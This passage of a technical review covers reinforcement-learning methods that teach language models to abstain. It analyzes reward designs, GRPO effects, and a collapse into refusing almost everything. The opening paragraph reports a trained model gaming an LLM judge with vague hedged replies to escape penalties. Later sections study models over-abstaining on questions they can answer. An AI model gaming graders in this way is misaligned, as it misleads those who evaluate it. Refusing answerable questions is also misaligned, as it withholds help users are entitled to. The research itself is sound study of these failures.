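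When Gao and colleagues used a single language model to judge whether responses were correct, wrong or abstaining, the model being trained learned to give vague replies. Such a reply could pass as correct if it contained the answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so it escaped the error penalty. They then searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know", counted any response with one as an abstention, and sent only the others to the judge. The drawback is that a hedged reply now counts as an abstention even if it contains the right answer.

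### Changing the score for an abstention

If the threshold formula describes what training does, a higher abstention reward should produce a more cautious model. Wei and colleagues tested three values on Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval, and the results on CRAG move in the predicted direction:

| Abstention reward | Threshold by the formula | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
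| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The formula also predicts which answers should disappear as the reward for "I don't know" rises. From −0.5 to 0, the model should give up answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right. Answers fell by 8.6 points, of which only 1.1 points (13%) were correct. From 0 to +0.5, it should give up answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. Answers fell by 9.7 points, of which 6.1 points (63%) were correct. These figures are rough because they are net differences between separately trained models. They suggest that the half-point bonus removed mostly correct answers, while the half-point penalty brought back mainly wrong ones.

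The researchers conclude that 0 is the best training score for an abstention. That is partly because their measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, also scores an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher than the model trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. If it is worth minus half a point, the model trained with 0 scores higher, by 25.2 to 23.1.

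In an independent replication, the abstention reward had much less control over how often models answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, repeated TruthRL training with the same three abstention rewards on three models and three sets of factual questions, all without retrieval. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points between the lowest and the highest reward. In the ninth, coverage rose by seven points when it should have fallen. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions in PopQA when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and 46% when it was +0.5.

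They also tried abstention rewards close to the score for a wrong answer. When the reward was −1, equal to that score, Qwen2.5 7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further changed it little. The formula gives a threshold of 0.05 for a reward of −0.9, so the model should still have answered unless it was almost certain to be wrong.

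The way GRPO computes advantages can explain much of this. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between two scores and keeps only their order. In a group with one attempt and seven abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.38 if the attempt is wrong and −0.38 if it is right. These numbers are the same for every abstention reward between −1 and +1, so the break-even chance of being right is one half for such a group. The abstention reward has more influence in groups with more attempts, but less than the formula implies. With six attempts and two abstentions, a reward of −0.9 gives a break-even chance of about 0.23, compared with 0.05 from the formula.

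Gao and colleagues also point out that in groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, any abstention reward above the score for an error gives "I don't know" the same positive advantage. When they sampled responses from two untrained models, these made up most of the groups that could affect abstention. At the neutral setting of 0, the distortions cancel out and the break-even chance stays at one half for every mix of responses. At other settings, the formula gives the policy that would earn the most reward, but GRPO pulls the model back toward a threshold of one half, and does so more strongly the more often the model abstains. This could partly explain why Wei and colleagues saw a wider spread, since their models had web pages to draw on and attempted most questions.

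### Does the model learn what it knows?

In their conference summary, Wei and colleagues suggest that TruthRL makes a model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Their main evidence comes from difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The ternary model abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% wrong, while the supervised and binary models were wrong on nearly all. This is good evidence that the ternary model confabulates less, but it can't show whether the model abstains too often. Every abstention is warranted on questions the model always gets wrong, so a model that never answered anything would have had a perfect result.

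The averages from memory are more informative, because with retrieval, the correct answers a model gains by reading web pages better can hide those it loses by abstaining. Without the pages, ternary training lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen, while binary training raised it by 4.6 and 5.9 points. The ternary models therefore lost at least some answers that the untrained models had got right, and probably more than the net figures indicate, since training may also have added new correct answers. TruthRL's own experiments don't rule out over-abstention, and the results from memory suggest it.

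Gao and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained and tested models on answering NaturalQuestions from memory. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38.7% of the questions correctly before training, 34.9% after ternary training and 56.3% after binary training. Ternary training lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 23.0% to 11.9%, and the model abstained on 83% of the questions. Llama's accuracy on biomedical questions also dropped by almost 17 points. Gao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they may have had less reason to tune ternary training well, but they did try several batch sizes.

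These figures are consistent with the reward working as intended. The ternary Llama model abstained on 53.6% of the questions and had 21.4 points fewer correct answers than the binary model. If the two models had the same knowledge, about 40% of the abstentions replaced a correct answer, which is a lot of over-abstention in the strict sense. But with the threshold at one half, the trade was still worthwhile, because correct minus wrong was 23.4 for the ternary model and 12.6 for the binary one. A developer who finds 40% too high would need a lower error penalty or a lower reward for abstaining, and the experiments with different abstention rewards cast doubt on how well either would work under GRPO.

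Zhang and colleagues measured over-abstention most directly, by checking how the untrained model had answered each question on which TruthRL later abstained. On average, the untrained model had been wrong on 84% of them. The other 16% were over-abstentions, at least judged by what the model knew before training. Some of these would occur even if the model knew exactly how likely it was to be right, because a model that abstains whenever that likelihood is below one half will abstain on questions it gets right 40% of the time.

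Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a simple filter on the untrained model could decide when to abstain as accurately as the trained model. The filter sampled ten more answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and withheld the original answer if the ten were too scattered. When set to withhold as many answers as TruthRL, it was right to withhold them 85% of the time, no worse than the trained model. A cruder filter, based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, was right 59% of the time. The information about what the model knows was therefore already present before training, spread over several samples. TruthRL seems to have taught the model to act on that information in a single response, which takes less compute, rather than to have given it a new kind of self-knowledge.

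TruthRL produced better answers as well as a better filter. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, where models tend to guess. Correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

The trained models also still guess too much on some questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four test sets, Llama without retrieval gave 8.2% right answers and 16.0% wrong ones. It was right on about a third of the questions it attempted, well below the break-even point of one half. In all four combinations of model and retrieval setting, a model that abstained on every MuSiQue question would have scored slightly higher than TruthRL. The same model can therefore be overcautious on familiar questions and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, and changing a single abstention reward would reduce one problem but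 worsen the other.

The filter suggests another design, in which the model is trained only to answer correctly and a separate classifier decides when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models this way and added a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is right. When the classifier withheld as many answers as TruthRL did with an abstention reward of 0, 26.0% of the remaining answers were wrong on average, against 26.9% for TruthRL. The advantage came from the one reasoning model in the test, and the methods were about equal on the other two. A developer can adjust how often the classifier withholds answers after training by moving its cutoff, whereas changing how often TruthRL abstains requires retraining, with uncertain results. But correctness-only training leaves the underlying model in the habit of guessing, so anyone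 who runs it without the classifier gets all of its guesses.

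## Setting the price of "I don't know" question by question

A ternary reward gives "I don't know" the same score on every question. This would be enough for a model that could always accurately estimate its chance of being right, but training on one question also changes how the model responds to others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) calculate in *Honesty Is a Race* that this change is roughly proportional to how similarly the questions act on the model's parameters. A group in which "I don't know" scores well can therefore make the model more likely to abstain on questions it can answer.

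Several designs from 2026 set the abstention reward separately for each question to limit this spread. Some base the reward on whether the question has an answer, and others on how often the model answers it correctly.

### One reward for every question

A single fixed reward can have very different effects on different models. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with GRPO. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a fixed score that they varied between runs. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages correct, wrong and abstained:

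| Abstention reward | Threshold by the formula | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. Raising the reward from −0.25 to 0 increased Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78%, probably because the threshold for answering rose above the model's average accuracy. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted, just under the threshold of one half. Qwen was right on 71%, and the same change in reward raised its abstention rate by less than ten points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but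 Granite's increase is far too large to be chance.

Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems in Hendrycks Math, a set of hard problems without answer options, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues therefore added a supervised stage to teach Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning began. In one version they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". In the other they used R-Tuning, replacing the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The cells again give the percentages correct, wrong and abstained:

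| Abstention reward | MedMCQA, random | MedMCQA, R-Tuning | Mathematics, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 39 / 58 / 3 | 48 / 46 / 4 | 21 / 34 / 44 |
| −0.25 | 39 / 40 / 21 | 47 / 45 / 8 | 9 / 10 / 81 |
| 0 | 13 / 14 / 73 | 47 / 46 / 7 | 2 / 2 / 96 |
| 0.1 | – | 46 / 49 / 5 | 1 / 1 / 98 |

With R-Tuning, the reward for abstaining had almost no effect on the medical questions, but on mathematics the model still abstained on 44% of questions at −0.5. Lowering the reward to −0.95, almost the score for a wrong answer, cut abstention to 5%, but the model then got only 25% right. Random replacement did better on mathematics. At −0.5, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. Across these experiments, the same model with a reward of −0.25 abstained on 0%, 7%, 8%, 21% or 81% of questions, depending on the subject and the earlier training.

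But some over-abstention under a fixed reward is deliberate. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a model trained with an error penalty of 10, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.91. The model abstained on about a third of the problems in a mathematics test, and a model trained without the penalty got 75% of those problems right. Most of the abstentions were therefore unnecessary in the strict sense, but answering would have lost about 1.7 points per problem on average.

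### A reward that depends on whether the question has an answer

One way to protect answerable questions is to label them in advance and penalize abstaining on them. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples and then applied GRPO to the altered mathematics problems of Song and colleagues, mixed with the solvable originals. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the scores were:

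| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains what is missing |

One problem, for example, asks for the value of *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. "I don't know" alone earns 0.3, and pointing out that *y* is undefined earns the other 0.7. A small language model compares the explanation with a reference that a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote in advance.

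The model never sees the label, so it has to judge how likely a question is to be unanswerable. Suppose it would get 60% of answerable questions right and could explain 80% of the unanswerable ones. With no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, abstaining has the higher expected score once the model is 41% sure that the question has no answer. A penalty of 0.5 raises that figure to 56%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 65%. Liang and colleagues trained a model at each setting:

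| Score for abstaining on an answerable question | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained (false refusals) | Unanswerable: abstained (correct refusals) | Unanswerable: abstained and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Increasing the penalty from 0 to −1 reduced abstentions on answerable questions by 15.8 points and raised correct answers by 11.1, so about 70% of the additional answers were right. Nearly all of the gain in correct answers came between 0 and −0.5. Going from −0.5 to −1 mostly turned abstentions on answerable questions into wrong answers.

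Even with the strongest penalty, the model abstained on many answerable questions. The full model abstained on 20.4% of them and got 57.2% right, while a version trained without any unanswerable questions abstained on 0.5% and got 67.5% right, so roughly half of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. The full model also abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 4.4% for the other version. The benefit was smaller on Abstain-QA, a test built by other researchers, where correct refusals rose only from 30% to 40%.

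The design also penalizes honest abstention when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know. "I don't know" then scores −1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so even a guess with no chance of being right scores higher than abstaining. Answerability labels suit problems with missing information, but they encourage confabulation on hard factual questions.

### A reward that depends on the model's ability

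To close that gap, the abstention reward has to reflect what the particular model can do. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), a method for search agents, which are models that look up documents in several steps before answering. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the threshold equals the abstention reward.

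Before this training starts, a version of the model that doesn't abstain attempts every training question, and its success rate *p* sets the base reward for abstaining:

$$R = 1 - \max(p,\ 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ, which the researchers call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining pay less. If the estimate is accurate, answering scores better on average when *p* > 1 − *p*^γ. That puts the break-even point at 0.5 for γ = 1, at 0.38 for γ = 0.5 and at 0.245 for γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best. (The paper compares *p*^γ with 1 − *p*^γ instead, which would put the last figure at 0.03. But the average score for answering is *p*, not *p*^γ.)

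The second part of the method corrects the base reward when the model abstains too much or too little. Let μ be the average base reward in a batch of questions, which serves as the target share of abstentions (at least 0.05), and let *m* be the actual share. The abstention reward for a question then becomes

$$r = \begin{cases} R - \dfrac{m-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(R+1) & \text{if } m \ge \mu \\[2ex] R + \dfrac{\mu-m}{\mu}\,(1-R) & \text{if } m < \mu \end{cases}$$

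It falls to −1 if the model abstains every time and rises to 1 if it never does. To keep the reward from jumping around, the training program averages the deviation over recent steps and rounds it. With γ = 0.2 and a target of 20%, an easy and a hard question work out like this:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate, and average score for answering | 0.90 | 0.10 |
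| Abstention reward when the model abstains on 20% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Abstention reward when it abstains on 40% | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| Abstention reward when it abstains on 10% | 0.51 | 0.68 |

When abstentions are on target, the model should answer the easy question and abstain on the hard one. A fixed abstention reward of 0.245 would favor the same choices, but less reliably within a single group. On the easy question, an abstention is worth 0.02, so one right answer among 15 attempts is enough for the attempts to score higher on average. With the fixed reward, it would take four right answers.

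The correction can override the base reward. When the model abstains on 40% of the batch, guessing at the hard question scores 0.10 on average, while abstaining earns only 0.03. The correction also works like a quota. If the model had an even chance of getting each question right, answering all of them would be best at the base reward of 0.13. But the model would then miss its abstention target, and the correction would raise the abstention reward to 1.

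Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and tested it on three sets of questions that require several steps. Some runs began with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. These are the averages for those runs:

| Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
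| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave four points more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, at almost the same error rate. It abstained more than the model that hardly ever abstained, but only about 13% of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. Its advantage over a fixed reward was smaller at higher levels of abstention.

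Without the supervised start, a model trained with a fixed reward of just 0.05 abstained on 99.9% of questions, while one trained using AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 got 45.9% right and abstained on 24.6%. The batch correction might account for all of this improvement, since it makes constant abstention the lowest-scoring behavior whatever the individual estimates are. The published results include no run with the correction alone, so they don't show how much the question-by-question part contributes.

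### Estimating ability from the current group

GRPO samples several responses to each question, which provide a rough, current estimate of what the model can do. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, used these samples to train search agents, giving a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only when no response in the group was correct. In a 3-billion-parameter model, abstention was 53.1% when the reward was unconditional and 35.2% with this condition. Accuracy was 37.8%, still below the 45.1% from training on correctness alone. Accuracy rose to 44.8% and abstention fell to 16.8% when the researchers also suspended the reward for most of the early training and, later in training, on questions where the sampled answers varied widely.

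KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, applies a similar condition with stronger scores. Abstaining scores +1 if none of eight responses is correct and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any is. A model with an 8% chance of success per attempt will get at least one of eight attempts right about half the time, so KARL often penalizes abstaining even on fairly hard questions. But abstentions take the place of attempts, so the more a model abstains, the more likely a question is to look unsolvable. The success rate needed for an even chance of at least one correct answer rises to 16% with four attempts and 50% with one.

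Gao and colleagues reduce this danger by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions carry a binary reward, which builds up accuracy, and the other half carry the new reward, which keeps some abstentions alive. In the second stage all questions carry the new reward. On NaturalQuestions, the results compare with the ternary reward as follows:

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
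|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL clearly reduced over-abstention but increased confabulation. Of the additional answers, 60% were right for Llama but only 43% for Qwen, so the ternary reward was still better for Qwen if errors and correct answers are weighted equally. The two stages also seem to matter more than the conditional reward. With the conditional reward alone, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, almost the same as with the ternary reward. When the first stage used only the binary reward, abstention disappeared and never came back, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

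*TIAR* makes a gentler change. It keeps the ternary reward and computes the advantages as usual, then adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. Changing the reward itself would also shift the group's mean and standard deviation, which would weaken the signal for rare correct answers on hard questions. In the earlier group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, *p̂* is one third and the advantage of abstaining rises from +0.30 to +0.63. In the group with six right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the advantage of abstaining falls from −0.90 to −1.61.

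This adjustment never changes whether the reward favors answering or abstaining. The ternary reward already favors abstaining exactly when fewer than half of the attempts are right, and the added term is positive in the same cases. So the method can speed up learning, but the break-even point stays at one half.

The measured benefit is small. The adjusted Llama model had a better abstention score than the ternary one on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that include questions a model should decline. If each dataset were a coin flip, the adjusted model would win at least 17 more than a third of the time. Each result also comes from a single training run, and results seem to vary a lot between runs. Accuracy on one dataset was 54% without the added term, 37% with the term at 30% strength, and 55% at full strength.

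### Wrong labels and outdated estimates

All of these rewards depend on information that can be wrong. Song and colleagues checked a sample of their altered problems and found that 13% had not been altered successfully. If the same share of Abstain-R1's unanswerable training questions is solvable, then on about 4% of all its training questions the model earns a reward for saying "I don't know" when it should answer, and earns nothing for a correct solution.

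Estimates of a model's ability go out of date because training changes the model. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identified this problem in supervised fine-tuning, where developers often decide before training which questions to label "I don't know". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered most reliably. Its accuracy improved on 69% of the other questions in the set that it had previously got right less than half the time. Labels assigned before this training would have taught the model to abstain on some questions it had since learned to answer.

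AWA-RL has the same weakness, since it estimates ability only once. Suppose the original estimate for a question was 0.1, so abstaining earns 0.37 with γ = 0.2. If training then raises the model's chance of answering correctly to 0.3, abstaining still scores higher. An updated estimate would lower the abstention reward to 0.21 and make answering the better choice. The batch correction doesn't help, because its target comes from the same old estimates. An estimate that is too high encourages guessing. If the estimate is 0.9 when the real chance is 0.1, abstaining earns only 0.02, so guessing scores higher.

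Estimates from the current group stay up to date, but they rest on few samples. When Gao and colleagues cut the group from eight responses to four, more solvable questions looked unsolvable. Abstention rose from 40.6% to 56.8%, and accuracy fell by more than ten points. Grading errors can do as much damage by making unsolvable questions look solvable. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in 20, a question that the model always gets wrong will look solvable in about a third of groups of eight. In those groups, training penalizes abstaining and reinforces the wrong answer that the grader accepted.

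The choice of training questions also affects how often a model abstains. In another test, Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time. Nearly every group then contained a correct answer, so the reward almost never favored abstaining. On the usual test questions, the model abstained on 0.5% and answered 51% wrong.

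## When an error penalty teaches a model to decline everything

An error penalty can make a model abstain much more than its threshold implies. When Jha and colleagues gave 0.3 points for "I don't know", their Granite model abstained on every medical question, although it had got 45% of them right before training. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained in small steps on scores with an error penalty can drift toward abstaining on everything, including questions it nearly always gets right, whereas a perfectly rational test-taker would still answer the questions above the threshold. This can happen because a training step that discourages answering one question usually discourages answering others too.

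### The conditions for a collapse

The proof needs three conditions. If any one of them is missing, the collapse doesn't occur in the models that Che and colleagues analyze:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The questions share parameters. In the proof, the tendency to answer depends on a general inclination, common to all questions, and on a confidence signal that varies only within fixed limits.
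- Abstaining is a discrete action, which the model either takes or doesn't. An abstention earns the same score whether or not the model would have been right.

Suppose that a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of its questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half. These are its average scores per question:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Answering an easy question (0.9) | +0.8 | +0.45 |
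| Answering a hard question (0.2) | −0.6 | −3.4 |
| Answering everything | **+0.1** | **−1.475** |
| Answering only the easy half | +0.4 | +0.225 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0 | 0 |

At both penalties, the best policy is to answer only the easy half. But at λ = 4.5, each hard question pushes the model away from answering with a strength of 3.4, while each easy one pushes it toward answering with a strength of only 0.45. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, it becomes less inclined to answer any question and stops answering the easy ones too. At λ = 1, the strengths are 0.6 for hard questions and 0.8 for easy ones, so the model becomes more inclined to answer and has time to learn the difference. For this mixture, the inclination to answer falls when the penalty is above about 1.22.

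If every question had its own parameter, the hard questions couldn't affect the easy ones. With a weak anchor, the model would then learn to answer the easy half and abstain on the rest, as the threshold formula predicts.

### Why the KL anchor doesn't prevent it

The KL anchor exists to keep a model close to its starting point, so one might expect it to stop a model that used to answer nearly everything from answering nothing. To see why it doesn't, let *u* be the probability that the model answers and *v* the log-odds, ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)), which training adjusts. A small change in *v* changes *u* by *u*(1 − *u*) times as much. If answering scores *m* on average and abstaining scores 0, the total push on *v* is

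$$u(1-u)\,\bigl[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\bigr]$$

where *v*₀ is the log-odds in the reference model and β is the strength of the anchor. The factor *u*(1 − *u*) multiplies both the reward's push and the anchor's pull, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. With λ = 4.5, β = 0.001 and a model that initially answers 88% of all questions, the example works out like this:

| Answer rate | Reward's push toward abstaining | Anchor's pull toward answering |
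|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.00007 |
| 0.01% | 0.00015 | 0.000001 |

By the last row, both forces are too small to change the model much, and the anchor is still more than 100 times weaker than the reward. Che and colleagues estimate that even with β at 0.01, the two would balance at an answer rate of about one in ten trillion.

The anchor also does little to discourage complete abstention. In the example, abstaining on every question adds a penalty of 2.12β per question but avoids a loss of 1.30 points, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if β exceeds about 0.6. Che and colleagues give the usual range of β as 0.001 to 0.05.

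KL divergence isn't symmetric, so reversing the KL penalty would change its effect. The usual version averages over the trained model's responses. The reverse averages over the reference model's, and its pull toward answering doesn't fade as answers become rare, so it holds the answer rate at a floor roughly proportional to β. GRPO's standard per-token KL estimate has the gradient of this reverse version on average, but nearly all of its pull comes from sampled answers, and a model that answers once in 10,000 tries rarely produces one. The floor would be low anyway, about 0.06% in the example with plain gradient steps.

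A developer who watches only the reward can easily mistake a collapse for progress. In the example, the average reward starts at about −1.3 and climbs steadily toward 0 as the model answers less often. Tracking coverage would reveal the problem.

The model can eventually recover, because it still answers occasionally and slowly learns from those answers to favor the easy questions. The time this takes grows exponentially with how sharply the model has to separate easy questions from hard ones. Che and colleagues simulated the same mixture at λ = 4.5 with a strong confidence signal, where the best policy answers 47% of the questions. After 10,000 steps, the simulated model was still more likely to abstain than to answer on every question. At λ = 1, it matched the best policy.

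### How GRPO changes the penalty

These results assume plain gradient steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the effect of the abstention reward and, once answers become rare, removes the effect of the error penalty's size. If a group of *G* responses contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong. In a group of eight, the advantage is ±2.65 whether the error penalty is 1 point or 100.

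GRPO then behaves as if λ were 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average advantage is (2*p* − 1)√(*G* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. A designer who chose λ = 4.5 to set a threshold of 0.82 therefore gets a threshold of 0.5. On a question with *p* = 0.7, answering loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO reinforces it with an average advantage of +1.06.

In large groups with several answers, the designed threshold still roughly applies. Training therefore discourages answering the question with *p* = 0.7 while answers are common and encourages it once they are rare, so the model settles at around one answer per group. The group size then determines how often the model abstains on such questions, although developers usually choose it for other reasons.

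The same effect could stop a collapse partway. In the example mixture the model is right 55% of the time on average, so GRPO should start raising the answer rate again once it falls well below one answer per group. If the average were under one half, the answer rate would keep falling. This may help explain why a search agent that Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions. The formula gives a threshold of 0.05, but with few answers left, the success rate needed under GRPO would have been one half.

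A common way to avoid wasted training steps is to discard groups whose responses all score the same, but this doesn't fix the problem. Che and colleagues show that the filter makes each step larger but requires proportionally more samples, so the drift per sampled response doesn't change.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, ran into the same problem while training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt with GRPO had produced a model that made about the same number of errors at every threshold. When He and colleagues repeated that attempt, they found that most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the division erased the size of the penalty. They removed the division and scaled down all the scores at high thresholds, where the large penalties would otherwise have made training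 unstable.

With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to adjust how often it abstained to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the highest threshold requires. When the researchers put the division back, the model again abstained about equally often at every threshold.

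### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested their theory by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions. They built the training mixture to meet the first condition. On 80% of the questions, the model was right only 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. With λ at 4.5, a model that answered every question lost an average of about two points per question.

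The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that the model would answer. They used a training method without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the distortion from that division can't have caused the results.

They trained the smaller model three times and tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. Yet when they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so nearly all of these abstentions were over-abstentions in the strict sense.

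The control runs repeated each main run without the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the anchor on those questions. The median probability stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had suppressed answers to the easy ones. In the main runs, the reward and anchor gradients also faded together, as the theory predicts. By the end, the reward gradient measured zero and the anchor gradient was less than a billionth, while the reward gradient in a control run was 108.

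The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model only once. It declined more often from the start, answering about half of the easy questions when it had the option to refuse, and by step 10 it too was declining almost everything. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 1.0 between about steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many easy questions. A run of 5,000 steps would have left the model declining almost everything.

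TruthRL and TIAR both reduced confabulation with a ternary reward, and neither collapsed into declining every question. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, since GRPO replaces the designed penalty with 1 and both methods had already set λ to 1. The questions used to train the two methods may also have been easy enough that a model gained points by answering everything, especially where it had web pages to consult. If answering everything did lose points, a rising reward over a run of normal length could be a sign of a slow collapse.

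The point about easy questions fits TruthRL's main experiment, in which the untrained Llama model, given web pages, had slightly more right answers than wrong ones. It is a weaker fit for the experiments in which models answered from memory. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B was wrong far more often than right, so answering everything would have lost points even at λ = 1, yet the trained model still answered almost a third of the questions. Losing points on average therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to decline everything, possibly because real models can tell easy questions from hard ones better than the theory assumes.

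The models that He and colleagues trained didn't collapse either, although abstaining was a discrete action for them too. The mix of thresholds may have prevented this. At the start of training, answering everything would have lost points only if the model got fewer than about 58% of the training questions right. By the end, after the researchers softened the penalties, the figure was about 41%.

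Che and colleagues tested a narrow case. Both models come from the same family, and the researchers designed the mixtures to provoke a collapse. The forced choice of a first token made refusing a single, simple action, and they didn't test refusals in free text. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals share parameters, so the experiments are the only evidence about such models.

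The first condition may be common in practice, though. At least 33 models on the original AA-Omniscience leaderboard lost more points than they gained at λ = 1. Che and colleagues calculate that if each of these models answers whenever its confidence exceeds some fixed level, training with that penalty on such questions would at first push them toward abstention.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

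As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. When people use the model, a program replaces the answer with "I don't know" if *c* is below a threshold, which the operator can change without retraining.

To encourage honest reports, the reward includes a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best average score for reporting the true probability. The best-known one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average penalty is

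$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. With *p* = 0.7, a report of 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, a report of 0.9 costs 0.25 and a report of 1 costs 0.30.

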